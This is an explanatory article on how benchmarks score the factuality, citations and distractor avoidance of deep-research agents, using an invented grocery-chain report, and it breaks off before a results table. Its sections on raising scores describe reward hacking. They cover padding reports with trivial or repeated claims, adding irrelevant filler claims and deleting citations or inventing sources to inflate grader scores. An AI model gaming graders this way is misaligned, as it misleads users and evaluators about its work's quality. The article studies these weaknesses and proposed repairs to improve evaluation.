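# Measuring factuality and distractor avoidance in deep-research agents

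## How a deep-research agent produces a report, and what gets scored

A deep-research agent is an AI system that takes a question, plans searches, reads many documents and writes a long report with citations. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity each offer one. People use these agents for market analyses, policy briefs and similar work. The agents can do hours of desk research in minutes, according to *DeepResearch Bench*, a set of 100 expert-written tasks for testing them.

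Factuality measures whether a report's claims are accurate, and distractor avoidance measures whether the agent kept out irrelevant or misleading material, called distractors. *DRBench* (2025), a collection of 100 business research tasks from ServiceNow Research and several universities, reports both scores.

A deep-research agent searches repeatedly, using what it has already found to decide what to look for next. In retrieval-augmented generation, an older and simpler arrangement, a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) receives a few passages from a single search and answers from them. *Characterizing Deep Research* (Java, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough guide, in which a deep-research task typically takes at least ten search queries and twenty passages of text, and at least one part of it needs non-trivial reasoning.

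### From question to report

A deep-research agent starts by making a plan. In ChatGPT, the system proposes a research plan that the user can edit, and the user can choose websites and files for the agent to work from, according to the help page *Deep research in ChatGPT*. To make a plan, the model splits the question into smaller ones. *Deep Research*, a survey by Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), describes several ways to do this. The model can write all the smaller questions at once, which is fast, but then no search can build on the result of another. It can also write them one at a time, taking the last answer into account, or explore several branches and drop the poor ones.

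A plan can go wrong by leaving out part of what the user asked. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that looks for jobs but ignores the user's condition that they be full-time. The researchers split each question into its conditions and measured the share that the agent's actions never addressed, which ranged from 4% for OpenAI's agent to 28% for Salesforce's. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers picked questions on which two other agents had done badly.

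An agent can also fail to notice that it is missing information. In one *DRBench* task, the agent has to explain how a grocery chain could use FSMA 204, the US food-traceability regulation, to improve food safety and customer trust. FSMA 204 isn't mentioned in the company's files, so the agent has to look it up on the web. The agents instead searched for phrases such as "food safety best practices", and none of them found the regulation.

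How much damage a bad plan does depends on the task. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) traced each failed run back to the earliest stage from which the agent could no longer recover. On BrowseComp, a test whose questions have short but hard-to-find answers, about 78% of failures began with a wrong search direction. On GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, about 6% did, and more failures began later, when the agent put its findings together.

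Next, the agent sends queries to a web search engine and, in a business setting, searches shared folders, emails and chat logs. The results mix useful documents with useless ones, so distractors first enter the agent's material at this step. The agent also misses material it needs here. Java and colleagues worked out the smallest set of queries that would find everything a question required, and compared it with the queries four agents made. The agents covered between 47% and 66% of the necessary queries.

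The agent then reads what it found and takes notes. A long run finds more text than a model can easily work with at once, so many systems split the work among several models or several copies of one. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes a system in which an orchestrator assigns search tasks, reader agents pull cited snippets from documents, an aggregator merges the snippets for each task into a "mini-report", and a writer turns the mini-reports into the final text. A fact may therefore be rewritten three or four times before a person sees it.

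In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) compare this to a game of telephone and measure what gets lost. They ran three open-source systems (Nvidia's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit) on 20 research questions. They then sampled sentences from each component's output and checked them against the text the component had received. A sentence failed if it made a claim the input did not support, or if it lost the citations that belonged with it.

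Among components that summarised one page at a time, 0.9% of sentences failed in MS-Agent and 14.9% in TrajectoryKit. AI-Q's search tool summarises all the pages for a query together, and 62% of its sentences failed. In components that turned search results into research notes, 47% to 71% of sentences failed. Merging sources seems to be much harder than summarising one, but the components also ran on models of different strength, so the comparison is imperfect. The automatic checker matched human labels on 76% of the 50 sentences that people reviewed, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

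The agent also decides which documents to trust while taking notes. Zhan and colleagues found that agents drew less and less on new material as a run went on, even when the later documents were more relevant. Agents also preferred information that many passages repeated. Among highly relevant material, they ignored 84% of the small groups of similar passages, compared with 74% of the large ones. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related failure in which an agent faced with conflicting sources may rely on one it met early or the most prominent one, without checking it against the others. For example, an agent that opens an outdated memo before the current regulation could rely on the memo.

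Finally, the agent writes the report and attaches citations. In AI-Q, the orchestrator does this writing and introduced 85% of the errors in finished reports. It made far fewer mistakes per sentence than the note-taker, but everything it writes reaches the report, while many bad notes don't. About 70% of its errors concerned citations, such as dropping a citation that the notes contained or relying on a note that had none. The errors in reports by TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small model throughout, were more serious. About 95% were unsupported statements, typically a precise statistic attached to a source that didn't contain it.

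Examining only the last step can miss some errors. In one AI-Q run, the search tool summarised several pages about a new US Space Force office for activity near the Moon and added a promise to share tracking data, which appeared in none of them. The note-taker repeated the promise and attached the links. The orchestrator then summarised the note accurately, so the report cited real articles for a claim they didn't support.

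An early mistake can also steer later research if the agent plans new searches around it. Zhan and colleagues found this to be rare, with fewer than 2% of planned steps resting on an earlier unsupported claim in each of the five agents whose plans they could see. But for Google's and OpenAI's agents, more than 57% of the errors that led to further errors came in the first third of the run.

### What a benchmark measures

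A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare agents. The ground truth is whatever the benchmark's creators have decided is correct. For a short question, it may be a single name or date, and a program can check whether the agent's answer matches. *DeepSearchQA* (2026) points out that so many benchmarks stuck to single answers because grading them is inexpensive, objective, and practical at scale.

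A long report can't be scored by matching it against a single correct text, since two good reports on the same question might have almost no sentences in common. It makes dozens of claims, and some may be right while others are wrong. The evidence for one claim may be spread across several documents, so a checker has to find the relevant passages and combine them. *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026) says that a report can succeed or fail separately on factual support, coverage of the evidence, citations and the handling of contradictions, among other things, and concludes that one fixed score rarely captures them all.

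Checking by hand takes a long time. In Zhan and colleagues' study, two annotators went through 20 complete runs, including the searches and notes, and had about 8,800 separate items to check. Most benchmarks therefore use a grader, which is a language model or a pipeline built on one, to judge the report. Many papers call it an "LLM judge".

The grader still needs something to compare the report with. *DRBench* plants facts that a good report should contain in a fictional company's emails, chats, spreadsheets and PDFs. It calls these needed facts ground-truth insights. It also plants distractor facts in the files. Because all the planted facts are known, the grader can look for each one in the report.

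Most of the resulting scores are based on precision and recall, two ideas from the study of search engines. Precision is the share of what you got that you wanted, and recall is the share of what you wanted that you got. Suppose you go shopping with ten items on your list and come home with eight things, six of them from the list. Your precision is 6 out of 8 and your recall is 6 out of 10. Buying everything in the shop would give you perfect recall but very low precision, as would copying every file into a report.

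For a research report, recall is easier to compute than precision because the grader only has to look for each fact on a list of needed facts. Precision requires judging everything else in the report, and a fact that isn't on the list may still be useful to the reader. *DRBench* describes the usefulness of an unlisted fact as too subjective to grade automatically, so it measures recall of the needed facts.

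Scores like these measure the finished report and give little information about how the agent produced it. If a needed fact is missing, the agent may never have searched for it, or may have read the right file but left the fact out of its notes. *HiEviDR-Bench* (2026) criticizes existing evaluations for being unable to separate failures of retrieval from failures of reasoning or citation.

### An invented report to score

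The example below, including the company, its files and the report, is invented but loosely based on the *DRBench* grocery task. A grocery chain asks a deep-research agent, "How should the food-traceability rule change our plans?" The agent can search the web and the company's files.

The files contain four needed facts:

- 60 of the chain's 210 produce suppliers cannot yet send lot codes (codes that identify a batch of a product) electronically.
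- New warehouse scanners will cost $1.8 million.
- Three of the chain's five warehouses still record deliveries on paper.
- The contract for the warehouse software ends in March 2027.

The files also include eight distractor documents, each containing one distractor fact. Seven are irrelevant, such as a policy on holiday shifts and a quote for resurfacing a car park. The eighth is an outdated memo that gives January 20, 2026 as the deadline for complying with the rule.

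That date was the original compliance date of the US rule. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed moving it to July 20, 2028, in *Requirements for Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods*, and Congress pushed the deadline back to 2028, as Beach (2026) reported in *FDA meeting seeks to gather input on exemptions from Food Traceability Rule*. A chain that believed the memo would think it was already late and might rush work that it has until 2028 to finish.

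The agent's report makes ten claims. The table shows separately whether the cited source supports each claim and whether the claim is true, because a source can be wrong.

| No. | Claim in the report | Source it cites | Does the source support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 of 210 produce suppliers cannot yet send lot codes electronically (needed fact) | Supplier survey in the company's files | Yes | Yes |
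| 2 | New warehouse scanners will cost $1.8 million (needed fact) | Budget spreadsheet in the company's files | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | The rule covers fresh leafy greens | Web page A | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Companies must keep their tracing records for two years | Web page B | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | The FDA can ask for the records within 24 hours | Web page C | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | The deadline for complying is January 20, 2026 (distractor fact) | Outdated memo | Yes | No |
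| 7 | All store managers have finished traceability training | Holiday-shift policy (irrelevant distractor) | No | No |
| 8 | The rule covers some soft cheeses | Dead link | No page opens | Yes |
| 9 | The rule covers shell eggs | None | No source | Yes |
| 10 | Lot codes help a store find the affected batch in a recall | None | No source | Yes |

The report leaves out two of the four needed facts, those about the paper records and the software contract. Claim 7 cites the holiday-shift policy but doesn't repeat its distractor fact, that staff get twelve days' notice of holiday shifts. The report cites two distractor documents but includes only one distractor fact, the memo's deadline.

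## What counts as one claim

A factuality score is the number of claims that pass the grader's test divided by the number of claims the grader counted. How the grader splits a report into claims affects both numbers, so it can change the score without any change to the report. The invented grocery report makes ten claims, eight of them true. If the grader passes true claims, the report scores 80%. But three of the true claims name foods that the rule covers (leafy greens, some soft cheeses and shell eggs), and a grader could reasonably treat them as one claim. The report would then have six true claims out of eight, or 75%.

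### The units graders use

*FActScore* (2023), which set the pattern for later methods, counts atomic facts, which are short statements that each contain one piece of information. Whole sentences seemed too coarse because about 40% of the sentences ChatGPT wrote mixed supported and unsupported facts. The grader splits a text into atomic facts, checks each one against a source such as Wikipedia, and reports the share that is supported. As *OpenFActScore* (2025) points out, this method gives every fact equal weight. In the grocery report, the wrong deadline would count as much as the remark that lot codes help in a recall.

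Atomic facts work best for texts such as biographies, which contain little except facts. Other texts also contain advice, opinions and hypothetical examples, and a grader that counts these as claims will mark them as unsupported. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) therefore counts only verifiable claims. Each describes a single event or state, with the details needed to identify it, such as time and place. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" is one verifiable claim, though it could be split into three atomic facts. GPT-4's continuations of non-fiction books contained 2.31 verifiable claims per sentence, while its short stories contained only 0.03.

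*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) judges whole sentences, partly to avoid mistakes in splitting them, and a sentence fails if any part of it does. *DR3-Eval* (Xie, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) counts pairs of a claim and a source it cites, so a claim with two citations can count twice.

In *DRBench*, the agent writes a list of insights with citations, and the grader scores the items on that list. If the agent supplies only prose, a language model makes the list instead. The agent therefore usually decides how much to put into each item.

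### From a sentence to claims

Suppose the grocery report had put four of its claims into one sentence: "It covers fresh leafy greens, some soft cheeses and shell eggs, and its deadline was January 20 this year, which was unreasonably early, so the chain should hire a consultant."

An extractor, usually a language model given instructions and a few worked examples, first splits the sentence into three statements about foods, one about the deadline, one opinion and one piece of advice.

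Next, the extractor makes each statement understandable on its own. Nobody can check "It covers shell eggs" without knowing what "it" is, so the extractor replaces "it" with "the FDA's food-traceability rule." It also replaces "this year" with "2026." The extractor needs the surrounding text to do this. Song and colleagues give theirs up to three sentences before the one it is splitting and one sentence after.

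Finally, the extractor drops the opinion that the deadline was too early and the advice to hire a consultant. Four claims remain, and three are true. Other ways of counting the same sentence give different results:

| What the grader counts | Claims | True claims | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole sentence | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| The foods as one claim and the deadline as another | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Each food separately, and the deadline | 4 | 3 | 75% |
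| Every piece, with the opinion and the advice as failures | 6 | 3 | 50% |

The two middle rows are both reasonable ways to extract verifiable claims, and they differ by 25 percentage points.

The extractor can also omit claims or invent them. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner et al., 2024) uses the example "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." If the extractor returns only "Charles Babbage was a mathematician", the grader misses the false claims that he was French and a food critic. If it adds "Charles Babbage was a dancer", the grader penalizes the writer for a claim the extractor made up.

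*DecMetrics* (2025) warns that an extractor can also alter a claim so that it is factual but no longer represents the text. For example, an extractor might replace the report's outdated traceability deadline of 2026 with the new one, 2028, and so turn a false claim into a true one. Wanner and colleagues recommend checking each extracted claim against its original sentence and discarding any that the sentence doesn't support. This would catch the dancer and the altered date, but not the errors about Babbage that the extractor left out.

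In one comparison, researchers applied several splitting methods to the same biographies, which 12 language models had written about 500 people. The average number of claims per biography ranged from 20 to 44 depending on the method, and the average *FActScore* ranged from 24% to 35%. The lowest average, 24%, came from a method based on a grammatical parser, which often produced claims that didn't follow from the text. It was also the only method that ranked ChatGPT above GPT-4.

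Excluding the parser-based method, the averages ranged only from 33% to 35%, even though some methods produced twice as many claims as others. The choice among sensible methods therefore made little difference to an average over thousands of texts. It can matter much more for a single report, as the table shows, because the errors may all be in one or two sentences.

### Hard cases

In one *DRBench* task, the needed fact was that 85% of a grocery chain's transactions were linked to loyalty accounts "as of Q2 2024". An agent running on GPT-5 got full credit for giving the figure with its date, while one running on Llama 3.1 405B left out the date and got no credit. Requiring the date is strict but defensible, because the share may have changed since then.

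This test measured insight recall, the share of needed facts that appear in the report. The undated claim might well have passed a factuality check, because the company's files contain the figure. Leaving out a date makes a claim less useful but also removes a detail that could be wrong.

If a report gets a date wrong, its score depends on whether the date counts as part of a claim or as a separate claim. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) discusses the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million excluding overseas departments." One existing system splits it into three claims. The *VERISCORE* method keeps it as one, so a wrong year would fail the whole statement. *TriQua* checks the parts together but scores them separately, so a report with the wrong year would lose one point out of three.

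Liu and colleagues tested this partial credit on 157 biographies. With their main model, its scores differed from human scores by 8.2 percentage points on average, compared with 9.2 points when each claim had to pass or fail as a whole. However, the human scores were calculated as shares of atomic facts, so the comparison probably favours small units.

Hedged claims can be hard to grade. Suppose the grocery report had stated that the deadline "may be" January 20, 2026. If the extractor drops "may", the claim is false. If it keeps the word, the claim is hard to call false, although it could still mislead the chain. A grader that ignores hedges penalizes careful writing, but one that always accepts them lets an agent avoid errors by adding "may" to any doubtful statement. *FActScore* assumes that nobody could dispute whether a source supports a fact, which is often untrue for hedged claims.

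Some claims compare facts from two documents. An agent might write that the chain's warehouses are further behind than its suppliers, since 60% of the warehouses still record deliveries on paper and only 29% of the suppliers can't send lot codes electronically. No single document makes this comparison, so if the claim cites both files, a grader that checks one claim against one source at a time could fail it twice. Splitting the claim into two percentages would make it easy to check but would remove the comparison. Song and colleagues found many such statements in long answers to questions and concluded that some can't be made atomic without losing their meaning.

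A table row such as "Produce suppliers, 210, 60" means nothing without its column headings, so an extractor that works sentence by sentence may skip it or misread it. An extractor that does read the headings can count the row as one claim or count each number as a separate claim. If it counts each number, a table with ten rows and four columns of figures makes 40 claims, which could easily outnumber the claims in the surrounding prose.

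### Raising the score with easy claims

An agent can raise its factuality score without correcting any errors. If it added ten statements such as "Lettuce is a vegetable" and "The chain sells food" to the grocery report, 18 of the report's 20 claims would be true. The score would rise from 80% to 90%, but the deadline would still be wrong.

For *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained one copy of Mistral 7B, a small language model, to write biographies full of trivial facts, and another to repeat easy facts in different words. The normal model scored 54% on *FActScore*, while the copy that wrote trivial facts scored 83% and the one that repeated itself scored 78%. Even GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, reached 82% with trivial facts. The researchers also made about half of the supported claims in ordinary biographies false, then padded the biographies with easy sentences. With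 enough padding, the altered biographies outscored the originals.

Splitting claims finely can have a similar effect. Song and colleagues found that SAFE, another automatic checker, had produced four overlapping claims about Longwood House: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best, and that it is one of the best in the world. If the ranking were wrong, the first two claims would still be correct, giving a score of 50%. An agent that writes its own list of insights could deliberately raise its score this way by listing each safe detail separately and combining the doubtful ones. *DRBench* limits how many insights its grader reads, so an agent has less scope to pad its list.

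Researchers have proposed several repairs. Jiang and colleagues drop any claim that follows from another one and give more weight to informative claims, meaning those a reader couldn't have guessed from obvious facts, such as that the person exists. With this filter, scores for the trivial biographies fell from 83% to 36% and for the repetitive ones from 78% to 22%, but for the normal ones only from 54% to 50%. On medical questions, scores for the normal answers fell from 83% to 71%, so the filter can also lower the scores of texts that nobody padded.

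Song and colleagues address a different weakness, which is that a very short answer can score well by claiming almost nothing. They set an expected number of claims, K, equal to the median number across all the answers in a subject area. If S is the number of supported claims in an answer, then:

- precision P = S divided by the number of claims in the answer
- recall R = S divided by K, up to a maximum of 1
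- score = 2PR / (P + R), known as F1@K

The formula discourages short answers but not repetition. Suppose K is 10 and true claims count as supported. A report with two claims, both true, has perfect precision but a recall of 0.2, so it scores 33%. The grocery report has a precision and a recall of 0.8, so it scores 80%. But a report that reworded one true claim ten times would score 100% if the extractor kept every version.

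A claim can also be true, new and informative but irrelevant to the question. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) calls these filler claims. It finds that FactGRPO, a training method that rewards a model according to how many of its claims are supported, rewards a filler claim as much as a relevant one. A model can therefore learn to increase its reward by adding irrelevant claims. To address this, the researchers also scored answers with a version of *VERISCORE* that filters claims for relevance. Without such a filter, the grocery report's score could rise if it mentioned that staff get twelve days' notice of holiday shifts, which is a true but distracting fact.

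### How well extraction agrees with people

Xie and colleagues checked their system's extracted claims against human annotations and found a precision of 0.924 and a recall of 0.960, so the system missed about 4% of the claims the annotators marked. Errors of this size should have little effect on most scores, unless the missed claims are much more likely to be wrong than the rest.

*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 50 expert-level report tasks, extracts claims with a model that found 90.7% of the claims annotators had marked. The researchers chose it over a larger model that found 96.3% but cost about 16 times as much. Although the cheaper model found nearly all of the annotators' claims, it divided the text differently. It extracted only 5.2 claims per paragraph, while the annotators marked 7.2, so many of its claims must have covered two or more of theirs.

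Deciding which claims to check seems harder than finding them. Han and colleagues sort claims into six types and check three of them, which are claims with their own citation, uncited claims that rely on a citation earlier in the same paragraph, and uncited claims that rely on a citation in a previous paragraph. In one of their examples, a report cites a source for the high efficiency of a new kind of solar cell, then explains the improvement in the next sentence without a citation. The system checks the explanation against that source. The cheaper model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall as in the formula above, was only 79% for separating claims to check from claims to skip. If the model wrongly marks a claim to skip, the grader never checks it.

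## Supported by a source or true: what a factuality score counts

A grader can check whether the cited source supports each claim, meaning that the source states or entails it, or whether the claim is true, regardless of what the source contains. Most benchmarks for deep-research agents check support, but their names for the result can mislead. *DRBench* calls the share of supported claims "factuality" and Xie and colleagues call it "factual accuracy", although a report that faithfully repeated inaccurate sources could score 100% on either measure.

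### Supported but false, true but unsupported

In the grocery report, claims 1 to 5 are supported and true. Claim 6 is supported but false. The agent read the memo correctly, but the deadline in it was outdated, so the claim misled the chain.

Claims 8, 9 and 10 are true but unsupported, because claim 8's link is dead and claims 9 and 10 have no citation. Claim 7, about the managers' training, is neither supported nor true.

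A true claim can also cite a real page that doesn't support it. If claim 4, on keeping records for two years, had cited a page that only lists the foods the rule covers, the claim would still be true, but a reader who followed the link would find nothing about records.

A source can support a claim without using the same words. Han and colleagues give the example of a report claiming that a type of solar cell reaches efficiencies "above 45%" in the lab. The cited source gives 46.2% under concentrated light. The claim passes even though it doesn't mention the concentrated light, which a careful reader might want to know about.

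The truth of a claim can change while its support stays the same. The memo will always support claim 6, but the claim was true only until the deadline moved. Before then, a grader that tested truth would have passed it.

### How the benchmarks count

Benchmarks that test support differ mainly in how they treat claims without a usable source. *DRBench* fails them. If an item on the agent's list has no citation, or cites a source that doesn't exist, it counts as unfactual. The grader compares every other item with the document it cites:

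- factuality = supported items / all items

The grocery report has six supported claims out of ten, so it scores 60%. (*DRBench*'s grader reads only as many items as there are needed facts, plus five. Applied strictly, this limit would stop the grader after claim 9 and raise the score to 67%.)

Xie and colleagues ignore uncited claims, since they count only pairs of a claim c and a source s that it cites. V(c, s) is 1 if the source supports the claim and 0 if it doesn't:

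- factual accuracy = the sum of V(c, s) over all pairs / the number of pairs

The grocery report has eight pairs, and the source supports the claim in six of them, so it scores 75%.

*DeepResearch Bench* also uses pairs, in this case of a statement and a web address. If several statements cite the same address for the same fact, the grader keeps only one, so an agent gains nothing by rewording a well-sourced claim. The benchmark then reports two numbers. If N is the number of distinct pairs in a report and S is the number in which the page supports the statement:

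- citation accuracy = S / N, averaged over all tasks
- effective citations = S, averaged over all tasks

A report with no citations gets a citation accuracy of zero. If the grader treats the dead link as a failure, the grocery report would have a citation accuracy of 75% and six effective citations.

Averaging citation accuracy over tasks gives a short report as much weight as a long one. Suppose an agent gets one of two citations right on one task and 90 of 100 on another. Its citation accuracy is 70%, the average of 50% and 90%, although 89% of all its citations are right.

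The number of effective citations shows when an agent has achieved high citation accuracy by citing very little. In spring 2025, GPT-4o Search Preview, an OpenAI model with a search tool, had 88% citation accuracy but fewer than five effective citations per task. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had 81% accuracy but 111 effective citations per task.

Han and colleagues' grader also checks uncited claims that rely on an earlier citation. In the reports they examined, this raised the share of verifiable claims the grader could check from 62.5%, the share with their own citation, to about 91%. The grader would skip claims 9 and 10 in the grocery report because they don't rely on an earlier citation.

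Han and colleagues also separate sources that don't support a claim from sources that the grader couldn't read. Their grader labels each claim "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Error". The "Error" label covers dead links, paywalls and failures of the grader's own software. Their main formula keeps these claims in the denominator:

- claim factuality = supported claims / all verifiable claims

By this formula the grocery report scores 75%. Reproducibility, a separate measure, is the share of sources the grader could open, here seven out of eight, or 88%. Another grader could use the "Error" label to exclude the dead link, which would raise the report's score from 75% to 86%, or six out of seven.

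Counting claims as failures when their sources won't open can lower a factuality score considerably. When people checked a sample of 100 claims for Han and colleagues, they found 82 supported and 5 not supported. The other 13 presumably had sources that wouldn't open. The score is 82% if those 13 count as failures and 94% if they are left out.

There are good arguments both for penalizing an agent when the grader can't open a cited page and for leaving that citation out of the score. A page behind a paywall may well support the claim, and it seems unfair to penalize an agent because the grader has no subscription. But a web address that the agent made up won't open either, so if the grader leaves out every address that fails, an agent can invent sources without lowering its score.

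Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearchEval*, test truth instead. Their grader searches the web for evidence about every checkable statement, with or without a citation. It labels a statement "Right" if the evidence supports it, "Wrong" if the evidence contradicts it, and "Unknown" if there isn't enough evidence to decide:

- ratio = statements labelled "Right" / all statements

A grader that could judge every claim correctly would give the grocery report eight out of ten, or 80%. On the open web, however, it wouldn't find the chain's supplier survey, budget or training records, so it would label claims 1, 2 and 7 "Unknown". Six claims would remain "Right", giving 60%. The report also scores 60% under *DRBench*'s rule, but only three claims (3, 4 and 5) pass both tests.

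| Rule | Claims that pass | Claims counted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncited claims fail (*DRBench*) | 1–6 | 1–10 | 60% |
| Uncited claims don't count (Xie and colleagues, *DeepResearch Bench*) | 1–6 | 1–8 | 75% |
| Uncited claims and dead links don't count | 1–6 | 1–7 | 86% |
| True claims pass | 1–5 and 8–10 | 1–10 | 80% |

The same report scores from 60% to 86%, depending on the scoring rule. The outdated deadline is probably its most harmful mistake, but it counts as an error only under the last rule.

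Readers therefore can't compare scores from different benchmarks without knowing the scoring rules, and even the ranking of agents can reverse. In the spring of 2025, Perplexity Deep Research had the highest citation accuracy (90%) of the four deep-research agents in *DeepResearch Bench*, and OpenAI Deep Research had the lowest (78%). Wang and colleagues collected reports from nine systems later that year. Perplexity's reports came last, with 59% of statements rated "Right", while OpenAI's reached 76%. The tasks differed and the companies may have updated their agents, so the scoring rule is probably only part of the explanation.

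### Why test support

The main argument for testing whether a source supports a claim is that a reader can repeat the test. Someone who doubts that 60 suppliers can't send lot codes can check the supplier survey. If a grader instead judged the claim true after its own web search, the reader has to trust that search or do another one.

Support is also cheaper to test, because the document to read is already known. Han and colleagues report that checking 1,000 claims costs about $0.95 with GPT-5-mini, a small model. Wang and colleagues' grader uses the same model but can take up to 30 steps to search for evidence, and they list the cost of their evaluation as a limitation.

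For facts about a private company, a grader may only be able to check whether a source supports the claim, not whether it is true. Nobody outside the grocery chain has published the price of its scanners, for example, so a grader can only compare the claimed price with the budget spreadsheet.

Tests of support are also easier to repeat. Web pages change and search results vary, so Xie and colleagues give each task a fixed collection of web pages. Every agent searches the same material, and the grader checks claims against the same text. A fixed collection could make the task unrealistic, so they also ran two models with live web search on some of the English tasks. Factual accuracy rose by 1.3 percentage points for Qwen3-235B and fell by 0.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests that the fixed collection loses little realism.

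Checking whether a claim's source supports it also helps developers find the cause of an error. Claim 6 is false because the agent chose a bad source, and claim 7 is false because the agent wrote something its source didn't contain. Making the agent check the dates of documents might fix the first problem but wouldn't fix the second. A grader that only marked both claims false wouldn't show this difference.

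A grader that checks whether claims are true can make the same mistakes as the agent. Pages written before the deadline moved may still give January 20, 2026. If the grader found one of those pages and missed the newer ones, it would label claim 6 "Right".

### What a test of support misses

Wang and colleagues do not rely on citations alone because some reports have none, some claims appear in uncited passages, and a source can support a false claim.

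The last problem affects even carefully built benchmarks. Xie and colleagues deliberately include outdated, one-sided or inaccurate web pages to test whether agents can handle them. But the source in a pair can be any page in the collection, so an agent that accurately repeats an inaccurate page gets full credit for factual accuracy. Other benchmarks plant false sources specifically to test whether agents rely on them.

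Xie and colleagues also measure citation coverage, the share of the necessary documents that the report cites. If the four facts needed for the grocery chain's report were in separate files, the report would have cited two of the four, for a coverage of 50%. That score would show that the agent had overlooked useful files, but not that it had relied on an outdated one.

An agent can also write a claim first, from memory or a guess, and then search for a page that agrees. Suppose nine pages give 2028 as the deadline and one gives 2026. If the agent cites the page that gives 2026, the grader reads only that page and passes the claim. A person checking the citation could make the same mistake.

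A grader that counts only cited claims also misses uncited conclusions. Suppose the report had ended by saying that the chain was already breaking the law. This would be the most important sentence in the report, but it wouldn't have a citation, because the agent would have worked it out from the deadline.

Such a grader also gives agents a reason to remove citations. If the agent deleted the citations from claims 7 and 8, the grocery report would have six pairs, all supported, and its score would rise from 75% to 100%. The report would still make the same ten claims, two of them false, and would be harder to check.

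*DRBench*'s rule prevents this because it still counts a claim that loses its citation as a failure. But it also penalizes statements that hardly need a source, such as claim 10 (lot codes help a store find the affected batch in a recall). The agent could raise its score from 60% to 75% by deleting claims 9 and 10, which are both true. Han and colleagues avoid this by skipping claims that need no citation, although their grader often misjudges which claims to skip.

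Testing whether statements are true removes both incentives but adds the problem of the "Unknown" label. All nine systems that Wang and colleagues tested produced more "Unknown" statements than "Wrong" ones. The reports date from August to November 2025. The table gives the average number of statements per report for four of the systems, and its last column is recalculated without the "Unknown" statements.

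| System | Right | Wrong | Unknown | Ratio | Ratio without "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 47.7 | 2.2 | 8.0 | 82% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 66.7 | 4.2 | 16.2 | 77% | 94% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 35.0 | 2.7 | 8.2 | 76% | 93% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 36.2 | 9.1 | 16.1 | 59% | 80% |

An "Unknown" statement may be made up, or it may be true but the grader failed to find support for it. The published ratio counts both as failures, so a ratio of 59% doesn't mean that 41% of the statements were false. The grader found evidence against only about 15% of the statements in Perplexity's reports.

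### The quality of the sources

Some benchmarks rate the sources as well as the claims. In the system that Han and colleagues use, academic journals, official statistics and authoritative institutions count as reliable, while personal blogs, social media posts and unverified forums don't. Their measure requires a source to be both reliable and useful:

- reliability = sources that are reliable and support a claim / all sources used

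Rating sources for reliability would catch an agent that took its deadline from an anonymous forum. It might miss the outdated memo, because the rating depends on the kind of source and not its date. If the grader considered the chain's own files reliable, the grocery report would score six out of eight, and the claim taken from the memo would be one of the six.

Han and colleagues also measure whether a report depends too heavily on a few sources. They adapt the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which economists use to measure how far a few companies dominate a market. If N is the number of sources and each source's share is its fraction of all the citations:

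- HHI = the sum of the squared shares
- diversity = 10 × (1 − (HHI − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N))

The grocery report cites eight sources once each. Each source's share of the citations is 1/8, so the HHI is 1/8 and the diversity score is 10, the maximum. If the report had cited the memo seven times and the supplier survey once, the HHI would be 0.78 and the score 4.4.

A high diversity score doesn't guarantee independent evidence. A report citing eight news sites that all copied the same press release would also score 10. The grocery report scores a perfect 10 even though two of its eight sources are distractors.

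These measures feed into a broader score for information integrity, on which models without web search do very badly. GPT-5.2 scored 2.1 out of 10 when it wrote from memory and 5.6 when it could search. OpenAI's deep-research agent scored highest, at 7.0. A true statement with no working source gets no credit here, so the low scores don't show that a model's memory is mostly wrong.

WukLab's *SourceBench Leaderboard for cited source quality in generative engines* rates cited pages on eight qualities, including factual accuracy, objectivity, authority and how much advertising a page carries. Another is freshness, which would count against the memo. A page's overall rating doesn't show whether the page supports the particular claim that cites it, so it can only supplement a check of the claims.

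### Results

In *DRBench*'s 2025 results, the benchmark's own agent had a factuality score of 58.0% with GPT-4o and 72.1% with GPT-5. OpenAI Deep Research scored 83.6%. However, the GPT-5 agent had to find files through the company's email, chat and storage apps, while OpenAI Deep Research received the files directly. The table lists the two setups separately.

| Agent | Finds files through apps | Receives files directly |
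|---|---|---|
| *DRBench*'s agent on DeepSeek-V3.1 | 68.4% | 72.3% |
| *DRBench*'s agent on GPT-5 | 72.1% | 75.8% |
| Perplexity | not reported | 76.1% |
| Gemini | not reported | 81.3% |
| OpenAI Deep Research (GPT-5) | not reported | 83.6% |

When both agents have the same access to the files, OpenAI's lead over the benchmark's GPT-5 agent shrinks from 11.5 percentage points to 7.8. When the GPT-5 agent made a more detailed research plan, its factuality fell to 62.3% if it had to use the apps but rose slightly, to 77.0%, if it received the files directly. A GPT-4.1 agent that could only click through the apps in a browser scored 6.7%.

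Because uncited items fail, these percentages combine different faults. A score of 58% could come from an agent that often misreports its sources, or from one that reports them accurately but often omits the citations. The second agent would be much easier to fix.

Xie and colleagues tested eight models from 2025 in the same agent, using web page collections of different sizes. They measured size in tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model processes. The table shows factual accuracy for six of the models.

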